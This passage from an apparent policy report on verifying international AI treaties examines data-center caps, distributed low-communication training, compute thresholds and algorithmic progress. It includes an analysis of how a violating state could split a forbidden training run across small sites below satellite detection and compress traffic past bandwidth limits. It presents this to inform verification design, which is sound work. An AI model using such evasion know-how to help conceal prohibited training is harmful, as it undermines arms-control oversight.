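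The 2026 experiments are part of that progress, but they are still small. The two current-probe studies used one chip each, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight at a time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to replace their simulation with measurements of many chips training together, but they do not yet have the equipment.

The field is young. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a meeting of about 40 people as the first workshop on verifying AI treaties. By May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers had attended a one-day workshop on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. In the online discussion of the *System overview* design, one participant suggested verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. An agreement signed today would therefore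 have to depend mainly on people, inspections and simple physical limits.

### Rules that make use irrelevant

An agreement could avoid most of these difficulties by requiring certain data centers to shut down or by capping their size. Operating a site that was supposed to be shut down, or exceeding the cap, would be a violation whatever the chips were computing. Inspectors would have no reason to look at programs or customer data, so owners would risk exposing few secrets.

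Satellites can help verify a shutdown, because they can detect a running site's heat and turning cooling fans. The chips would have to be disconnected from power, though, not just idle. In the A100 measurements, an idle chip's power draw was so uncertain that a meter could not rule out hidden work using 26 percent of the chip's capacity.

A shutdown would be costly. At the $543 million a year that Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated for a 100-megawatt site, losing the 15.1 gigawatts in Epoch AI's dataset for a year would cost the owners about

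151 × $543 million ≈ $82 billion,

before counting the losses of everyone who uses their services. And because satellites can't reliably tell AI sites from other data centers, a shutdown based on size alone would hit ordinary computing as well.

A shutdown also gives little warning of breakout if the chips stay in place. Large radars took years to build, which gave the other side time to respond, but a closed data center is already built. If a state could restart a site in a week and satellites took a week to detect the restart, other states would have only the length of the training run to respond. Removing the chips would add time, but someone would have to guard them.

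A cap on the size of data centers is easier to verify than a limit on their use. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which limited the tonnage of battleships, are a precedent. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the signatories verified these limits without inspections, because warships looked different from merchant ships and were built in open shipyards. A cap on data centers would not even require telling one kind of site from another, since it would apply to all of them.

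Companies could continue most of their commercial work under a cap, because a few hundred chips can serve customers without a fast connection to thousands of others. They would lose some economies of scale and the ability to run their largest experiments. But a cap prevents a forbidden training run only if the run needs more chips than one permitted site can hold and several permitted sites can't do it together.

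## Experiments with training spread over many sites

Several permitted sites can train one model together, so a cap on the size of each site would not by itself prevent a forbidden training run. In 2026 Google researchers trained a model on chips in four regions of the United States, about as fast as if all the chips had been in one place. Volunteers have trained a larger model over ordinary internet connections, but even that run used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, xAI's 2025 frontier model.

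### Why ordinary training keeps chips together

Ordinary training needs fast connections because the chips combine their adjustments after every step. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the model, and no group can start the next step until all the adjustments are combined. Chips that share one copy of a large model must also pass intermediate results to each other within each step. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips update each other several times a second.

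Engineers design data centers around this traffic. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give typical speeds of hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in the same server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. An ordinary internet connection carries hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, over home internet connections. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take eight days and the whole training run 5,000 years.

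Tight coupling also makes training fragile. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Companies therefore have reason to loosen the coupling between chips even without an AI agreement.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train alone for many steps before it communicates (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). Every site starts a round with the same weights, takes *H* steps on its own text, and calculates how much its weights have changed. The sites average these changes, use the average to update the shared weights once, and begin the next round.

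Let θ be the shared weights at the start of a round, θᵢ the weights at site *i* at the end of it, and *k* the number of sites. In its simplest form the update is

Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

new θ = θ − α × Δ,

where α sets the size of the shared step. Suppose that one weight starts at 1.00 and four sites finish the round with 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. They have lowered it by 0.07 on average, so with α = 1 its new value is 0.93. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds, so a weight that keeps moving in one direction moves faster. This produced better models than plain averaging.

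The sites exchange data once every *H* steps instead of after every step, which reduces the traffic by a factor of *H*. In the earlier example of a model with 300 billion weights, a full set of adjustments was 600 gigabytes, or 4,800 gigabits. If two sites train it together and each step takes five seconds, ordinary training requires a connection of

4,800 gigabits ÷ 5 s = 960 gigabits per second.

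With *H* = 500, a round lasts 2,500 seconds, and the average falls to

4,800 gigabits ÷ 2,500 s ≈ 1.9 gigabits per second.

The lower figure assumes that the sites can send data while they train. In the original method, they stopped after each round to exchange everything at once. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them in turn while training continues. Storing each change in 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce the average to about 0.5 gigabits per second.

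Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo mainly on a model with 150 million weights, which they first trained conventionally for 24,000 steps. They then split the work among eight groups of chips that communicated every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same compute and text. Perplexity was 2.9 percent higher when the groups communicated every 1,000 steps than when they communicated every 50. The largest model in these experiments had 400 million weights, far too few to show whether the method would work for frontier models.

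### Training over the internet

Volunteers were pooling their computers before DiLoCo. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early project in which they took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken a server with eight Nvidia V100 chips more than three months. The table compares three later runs, using figures from Epoch AI, Avraham and colleagues, and *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Compute for the two 2026 runs was calculated by the usual rule of thumb.

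| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2024 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Weights | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Text fragments | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Participants | Up to 14 at once | Up to 20 at once | 330 in total |
| Hardware | 8 H100s each | At least 8 B200s each | Mostly consumer chips |
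| Efficiency | Computing 82% of the time | Computing 94.5% of the time | 63% of a central H100 cluster's output for the same computing power |

INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges. Each round took about 38 minutes of training and 8 minutes of communication. Covenant-72B trained a model seven times as large, but its participants needed only 70 seconds to communicate after each 20 minutes of training, because they sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, in two bits each, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. This reduced the data by a factor of 146.

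Lidin and colleagues report these times for connections of up to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Those speeds seem too low to be a participant's total. One participant's changes come to about 2 gigabytes after compression, so downloading 19 such sets at 500 megabits a second would take about ten minutes. The limit may have applied to each of a participant's eight chips.

The finished model was about as good as a conventionally trained one from three years earlier, Meta's Llama 2 70B (2023), which was trained on almost twice as much text. It scored higher than Llama 2 70B on two of seven tests and lower on five. The two models were trained on different text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

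In the Pluralis-8B run, each participant held only some of the model's layers, so people could contribute consumer chips that could not store the whole model. The run continued for 40 days while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Training on consumer chips could go untracked under an agreement that covered only data center chips, but this run used about an eighteenth of Covenant-72B's compute.

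### Training across a company's own campuses

Companies can afford much faster connections than volunteers, so they don't necessarily need DiLoCo. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings using ordinary synchronized methods. Nvidia tested a similar approach with a 340-billion-weight model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft plans a network of large AI data centers in different regions that can train models together.

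Epoch AI also worked out how a company could conduct a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The imagined model has 72 trillion weights, and the sites exchange 16 bits for each one after every step. Over connections of 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second, this takes

(72 × 10¹²) × 16 ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.19 seconds,

plus 0.024 seconds for light to travel through the fiber. Each step takes about five seconds, so the exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $240 billion for the buildings and chips.

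Google's newer work shows that distant campuses can also train a model together over ordinary connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, by Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), adds a central program that merges changes from whichever groups of chips are ready, so a slow or broken group does not hold up the others. The researchers trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight groups of chips in the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. Google puts the connection speed at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing links between data centers can usually provide (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*).

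This run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in the same data center. Conventional training over the same connections was more than ten times slower. However, the researchers call that comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve more bandwidth.

Satellites would still find large linked campuses. The smallest site in Epoch AI's plan has 300 MW, about 30 times the size at which open detection methods start to fail. But satellite images could not show whether the sites were training the same model. If an agreement capped each site at 100,000 H100-equivalents, eleven linked sites could match Colossus 2 without any exceeding the cap. The limit would have to apply to a state's total capacity, or inspectors would have to check what the sites were doing and how they were connected.

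Linking sites could also shorten the warning time. In the earlier examples, analysts had 26 months of warning, including a three-month training run, for a gigawatt campus they noticed early, and 15 months for a single first building. A state with enough workers and equipment could put up several such buildings at once in different places and have a gigawatt of capacity on the shorter schedule.

Companies still have reasons to prefer a single campus. Links between sites add points of failure and make the software more complex, and each location has its own permitting requirements and labor shortages. Epoch AI expects companies to build sites that reach a gigawatt or more and to link them mainly when they need over 10 gigawatts. An agreement that capped the size of individual sites would give companies a reason to link them sooner.

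### How far internet runs trail the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and that used in frontier runs about fivefold, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that rate it would close in about five years (4⁵ ≈ 1,000), though Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, or mid-2031.

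The 2026 results suggest it may take longer. In March, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind, but its compute was within the range Epoch AI had already given for earlier runs. Colossus 2, running at 40 percent of its chips' peak speed, could perform 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, about 7,000 times what Covenant-72B used.

The main limit on volunteer projects is how many chips they can attract. A single donation recently supported a much larger run than any in the table. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model that uses 23 billion of its weights for each text fragment and trains on 18 trillion fragments. This training run requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total.

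Epoch AI used two older networks to gauge how large volunteer training could become. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, could have performed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The equipment that secures Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, enough to buy a gigawatt AI site capable of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but will probably not catch up with the frontier this decade.

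That forecast is reassuring about volunteers, but a verifier can learn little from it about states. A state could use chips it already owned, so it would not need to recruit anyone. It would be limited by how many chips it had outside the other side's view and by how well the training methods worked on them.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

In reinforcement learning, the later phase of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores, most of the work needs little communication. Each machine can generate attempts independently with its own copy of the model. It only has to receive new weights from time to time and send its attempts back to the central chips, which use them to update the model.

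A model with 32 billion weights, the size of Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A machine needs about 17 minutes to download a new copy at 500 megabits a second. A 10,000-token attempt at a training problem is only about 40 kilobytes, so the machine can send it back in less than a millisecond at the same speed. The machine can keep working during the download, because training still works with attempts from a version of the model that is two to five updates old.

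INTELLECT-2 coordinated more than 800 machines in this way. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights, so about 80 percent of the work could happen almost anywhere. Prime Intellect ran the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster, which suggests that developers still prefer central clusters when they can get them.

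This makes reinforcement learning even harder to recognize with chip sensors, because generating attempts is inference. But the method improves a model that already exists, so a state would still have to do the main phase of training somewhere, unless it had a suitable model from before the agreement or could obtain one released by others.

### What many small sites would cost a violator

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that train across several clusters from communities that train over the internet. A state breaking an agreement might do something in between, training on its own data center chips at sites too small to attract attention. None of the runs described here did this at frontier scale.

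*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and that a ban would push violators toward such methods. Twenty of these sites would have 100,000 chips. If the chips were H100s, each site would draw about 5 MW, and satellite detection becomes unreliable below roughly 10 MW.

The training would probably take longer. Epoch AI, using data from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), estimates that going from one site to eight does as much harm as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in the number of sites has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a single site. For 20 sites the factor would be

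1.5^(log 20 ÷ log 8) ≈ 1.8,

and a three-month run would take about five and a half months. The other side would gain almost two and a half months of warning, but only if it had noticed something to begin with.

Google's 2026 experiments suggest a smaller penalty. With a model of 2 billion weights, ten times as much training text raised the average score on text tests by 6.7 points, so losing a factor of 1.5 should lower it by about one point. Training on eight groups of chips lowered the score by 0.7 points with the least text, but with 10 and 50 times as much, the scores were slightly higher than for conventional training. Differences this small may be noise. Results were also slightly worse with 16 groups, and Google tested quality only on models of up to 9 billion weights, so the penalty for a frontier model at 20 sites is unknown.

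Each site also needs more equipment than its share of the computing would suggest. In DiLoCo every site stores the whole model, so Covenant-72B required at least eight large chips from each participant. Dividing the model among sites, as Pluralis-8B did, avoids this but requires the sites to communicate constantly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds no clear measurements of how the costs change as models grow and sites become more scattered.

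Some of the volunteers' difficulties would matter less to a state. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists slow, unreliable networks, firewalls and incompatible software among the main obstacles and notes that no single operator controls the machines. A state that owned every site could standardize the software and lease better connections.

Staff numbers are harder to reduce. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a smaller site employs fewer people and has a lower public profile, so it leaves fewer traces. But each of twenty sites needs technicians, deliveries and electrical work, and more people in total may know enough to report the project. Finding one site might also lead investigators to the others through purchase records or network connections.

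Network traffic may reveal less about this kind of training than expected. For the model with 300 billion weights, 20 sites using 4-bit changes would each send about 0.9 gigabits a second on average, less than the capacity available to Google's sites over existing links. That volume alone would not stand out among data centers, though regular exchanges between the same sites might.

Compression also weakens the proposal to limit small groups of chips to slow outside connections. In the earlier example, a group limited to 0.4 megabytes a second needed 17 days to send a full set of adjustments. With Covenant-72B's compression, the set would shrink to about 8 gigabytes and take under six hours to send, although receiving the other groups' adjustments would take longer. Inspectors would therefore have to choose the limit with low-communication training in mind and combine it with other checks.

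Many small sites could thus replace a few large ones that are easy to watch, just as the Soviet Union's quickly installed radars might have replaced its large ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking AI chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding secret data centers.

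## How large a facility a forbidden training run needs, and how fast that size shrinks

To finish in 100 days, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs a site of about 290 MW, which satellites would almost certainly find. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 3 MW, well below the 10 MW or so at which open detection methods start to fail, yet several proposed agreements would ban or license runs of that size. The site needed to train a given model also shrinks over time, because chips do more computing per watt each year and better training methods get the same performance from less compute. At mid-range estimates of both trends, a model that needs a 290 MW site today would, in under three years, need a site of less than 10 MW.

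### From a compute threshold to a site

The number of chips depends on the size of the run and the time available:

chips = FLOP ÷ (speed per chip × utilization × time).

With utilization at 40 percent of peak speed, as in the earlier examples, one H100 performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 s ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2,900 of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s works out to 1 kW per chip, a fair round number for a current site with its cooling, though real sites vary. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the first Colossus at 300 MW for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or 1.5 kW each. Colossus 2, with newer chips, uses about 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling. Epoch AI's projection for Google's next Omaha building, due in 2028, works out to 0.26 kW.

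| Total compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Power at 1 kW each | At 0.85 kW (Colossus 2) | At 0.26 kW (Omaha, 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW | 0.25 MW | 0.08 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW | 2.5 MW | 0.8 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | 25 MW | 8 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW | 250 MW | 75 MW |

A violator willing to wait could use a smaller facility. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year instead of 100 days needs only about 7,900 H100-equivalents and 8 MW, which is below the detection limit. But the other side would have nine more months to notice, and the violator's methods would be out of date by the end of the run.

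### What the published proposals would forbid

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found that four, all from 2025, set numerical thresholds. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would ban very large training runs, license smaller ones, and limit each site's computing speed. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the ban at a lower threshold. A draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues is the strictest. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor much smaller ones. The table converts these limits into site sizes, using the same assumptions as before.

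| Limit | Proposed by | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti; Aguirre | 290,000 | 290 MW |
| Ban on sites faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Aguirre | 100,000 | 100 MW |
| Ban on sites faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | Miotti | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| Ban on runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| License for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | Miotti; Aguirre | 2,900 | 3 MW |
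| License for sites faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | Aguirre | 1,000 | 1 MW |
| Ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher | 290 | 0.3 MW |
| License for sites faster than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Miotti | 100 | 0.1 MW |
| Monitoring of sites with more than 16 H100s | Scher | 16 | 16 kW |

The bans at 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP per second are the only ones limited to sites that satellites can reliably find. Miotti's speed cap is at the limit of what satellites can reliably find. Verifying the lower thresholds in the table would require other evidence. Scher and colleagues would also monitor any run above 10²² FLOP, which three H100s could finish in 100 days, and ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, which 29 H100s could finish in the same time.

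Satellites can check only thresholds high enough to permit very large training runs. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so a ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed it. Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 26 days at 40 percent utilization. A ban above 10²⁵ FLOP would limit companies to roughly the compute used for the leading models of 2024.

### Why a speed cap comes closest to the radar rule

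A cap on computing speed applies to a site, so analysts can check it without knowing which programs the chips are running. The 1972 limit on a radar's power and antenna area was similar, because it applied whatever the radar was doing on a given day. A limit on total FLOP instead applies to a training run, which may take a month or a year and is not visible from outside the building.

A speed cap also limits what a single site can train. In 100 days, a site at Miotti's cap could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A site at Aguirre's cap would reach that total in 290 days. Linking several permitted sites would shorten both times.

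Negotiators would have to agree on how to measure computing speed. Pilz and colleagues note that AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and partly to 8-bit ones, between 2019 and 2025. A chip typically works about twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, so the same site could be under a cap when measured in 16-bit operations and over it when measured in 8-bit ones.

Another weakness in the comparison with radars is that computing speed has no fixed relation to anything visible. A radar's reach continued to depend largely on its power and antenna area, so the 1972 limit meant much the same thing decades later. The parties could cap a site's electrical power instead of its computing speed, since satellites can estimate power more directly, but each new generation of chips would raise the amount of computing that the cap allowed.

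### How quickly training methods improve

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the reduction in compute needed to match an earlier model's performance. This progress is hard to measure from outside the AI companies. To illustrate why it matters, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute.

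The standard estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, also from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, but one is an admitted guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

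Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce these gains by experiment. They took a small transformer, the design behind current language models, and swapped out its improvements one at a time to see how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements had each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from an older design called the LSTM, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes raised the total to about 76 times, far short of the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had found for the whole period.

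The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, they estimated that efficiency had grown by a factor of 3,360 in total, or 2.1 a year. Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed only a factor of 2.6, or about 9 percent a year.

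This suggests that people with little compute gain little from better methods, but it offers limited reassurance because the sites in question are small only compared with the frontier. Even 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest threshold at which any of the four proposals bans a full training run, is 77 times the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. A violator training at that scale would already benefit from the transformer's advantage. The extrapolation is also long, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights.

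Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated better text from better models. They combined the published training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on every mixture. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they come to about

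12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44,

or 1.9 times a year. A violator could download all of these recipes and texts. Patel and Han warn, however, that careful selection of text may matter less for larger models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text.

Estimates from other methods are further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6 times a year at a fixed model size and amount of data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and it includes gains from the later phases of training. Some of this gain may come from training small models on larger models' answers, because the count leaves out the larger models' compute. A violator with access to a strong model might be able to do the same.

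*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Although it gives half the weight to the falling cost of running finished models, which is related to the cost of training them but not the same, 2.5 is still a reasonable middle figure.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the comparison. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the company can report a threefold gain. If it tried the new methods at the 2025 scale, the gain might be only 2.5-fold. A verifier instead needs to know how little compute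 the 2026 methods would need to match the 2025 model. If methods help less at smaller scales, that gain would be smaller still, so company figures may exaggerate how fast the compute needed for a forbidden model falls.

### More computing per watt

As chips improve, the same training run needs a smaller site. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing per watt of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 each year from 2019 to early 2025, almost entirely because chips became more efficient. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP that would need 290 MW today would need 216 MW next year and 161 MW the year after.

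Computing per watt may be improving faster than before. From Colossus 2 to the 2028 building in Omaha, it would more than triple in roughly two years, or grow about 1.8 times a year. However, the Omaha figure is a projection for one building with one company's chips.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss since February 2026

All the measurements of training methods described so far could be out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the main phase of training. The models were all tested on the same body of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training.

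*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks log-perplexity over time. This is the logarithm of the perplexity measure from the DiLoCo experiments. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell about 2 percent a year before the break and about 14 percent a year after it.

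Loss also falls when a company trains a larger model on more text, so better methods can account for only part of the change, and compute needs are not necessarily falling seven times as fast. But each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before, so larger runs alone would have to be very much larger to produce such a sharp break.

There is a less dramatic explanation. A user of the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and made use of computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. In that case the steep stretch is partly a correction. If the whole decline since late 2022 had been even, it would have been about

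(0.022 × 3.25 + 0.156 × 0.75) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.05 a year,

roughly twice the earlier rate instead of seven times. Nine months of data from one company can't settle whether the faster pace will last.

The measurements are open to question. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the set of test data is small and that the graph may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into fragments. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. The blog's author doubts that but considers it possible.

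For anyone setting a threshold, the flat part of the curve may matter more than the steep part. According to the blog, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after the main phase and from the move to reasoning models. A threshold based only on the main phase would have missed nearly all of that progress.

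Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. A limit on loss would have one clear advantage over a limit on compute, because it would account for better methods, which lower the loss. But satellites can't measure loss. Inspectors would need access to the model and a common test, and a state hiding a project would offer neither. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's loss curve and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would not cover that phase of training.

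### How long a threshold stays above 10 MW

Let *P* be the power that a run needs today, *g* the yearly gain from better methods and *e* the yearly gain in computing per watt. The site falls below 10 MW after

years = ln(*P* ÷ 10 MW) ÷ ln(*g* × *e*).

For a run that needs 290 MW, with *g* = 2.5 and *e* = 1.34, this gives

ln(29) ÷ ln(3.35) ≈ 2.8 years.

The table repeats the calculation for other rates of progress, with *e* always at 1.34.

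| Yearly gain from better methods | Basis | Years from 290 MW | Years from 29 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same total FLOP, better chips only | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 2.5× | Tadepalli, middle figure | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 6× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, upper end | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 16× | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, lower end | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 60× | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, upper end | 0.8 | 0.2 |

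If a treaty set a fixed limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on training runs, then for about 11 years satellites could find sites able to complete a forbidden run in 100 days. But within about three years, at the middle rate, a developer could train an equally capable model with less than a fifteenth of that compute, which the treaty would allow. The limit would therefore stop preventing the models its drafters were worried about long before it became hard to verify.

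The parties could lower the threshold each year to keep up, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that they would have to. The two argue that the search for hidden sites would fail before other controls did, because inspectors at a declared site can check each chip however low the threshold is.

Starting with a higher threshold adds little time. At the middle rate, each tenfold increase in the threshold adds 1.9 years. A violator who trains for a year instead of 100 days shortens the total by 1.1 years.

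### Whether the frontier stays large

Better methods also help whoever has the most chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates two effects of algorithmic progress: developers need less compute to reach a given capability, and they get a more capable model from a given amount of compute. Developers with large clusters have used the second effect to move further ahead. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. If those trends continued, the leading machine in 2030 would need 9 GW, about 900 times as much as a site at the detection limit.

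The most advanced models may therefore keep coming from sites too large to overlook, while a model of any fixed capability takes less and less computing power to train. How much this helps depends on the agreement's purpose. If each government mainly fears that the other will pull far ahead, it can watch the largest sites and worry less about the small ones. But small sites still matter if the agreement is meant to prevent models that can help design a biological weapon, because such a model is dangerous even when others have better ones.

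An agreement could also remove the lead that makes small sites less worrying. Suppose that the parties ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and progress continues at the middle rate. After three years, a hidden 10 MW site could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Lawful developers could still use 12 times as much, with the same improved methods. But if the parties had lowered the ban each year to hold capability steady, it would by then stand at

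10²⁷ ÷ 2.5³ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

and the hidden site could train a better model than anyone was allowed to build.

### How far to trust the projections

Progress is probably less smooth than these calculations assume. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which they estimate gave a 352-fold gain at 2023 scale. A 290 MW site is only 29 times the detection limit, so a discovery that gave a tenth of that gain, about 35-fold, could use up the whole margin at once. Progress could also nearly stop for several years.

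An agreement would affect the trend. If most gains appear only at large scale, a limit on large runs would slow progress, and Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers would find it harder to recognize such gains without large experiments. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether restrictions on research could slow the decline further. AI systems that do research could speed it up. In Tadepalli's simulations, software progress sped itself up without more chips in 49 percent of cases. He cautions that this figure is not a probability, and finds that uncertainty about efficiency gains affects the result more than all his other inputs combined.

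No one knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, either. The studies measure performance on tests or skill at predicting text, and it is hard to infer from either how much harm a model could do. A projection can show roughly when a 10 MW site will be able to train a model as good as today's, but not whether that model would be dangerous enough to concern the parties.

The projections are more useful for deciding how often to revise a threshold. The ABM Treaty provided for a review every five years, which suited radars because they took longer than that to build. Over five years, the facility that a forbidden training run needs would shrink from 290 MW to 0.7 MW at the middle rate, and to about 9 MW even at the slow end of Tadepalli's range. A threshold that the parties could enforce by satellite when they signed might therefore be unenforceable that way by the first review.

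## Chips that already exist: inventories, smuggling and estimates of hidden projects

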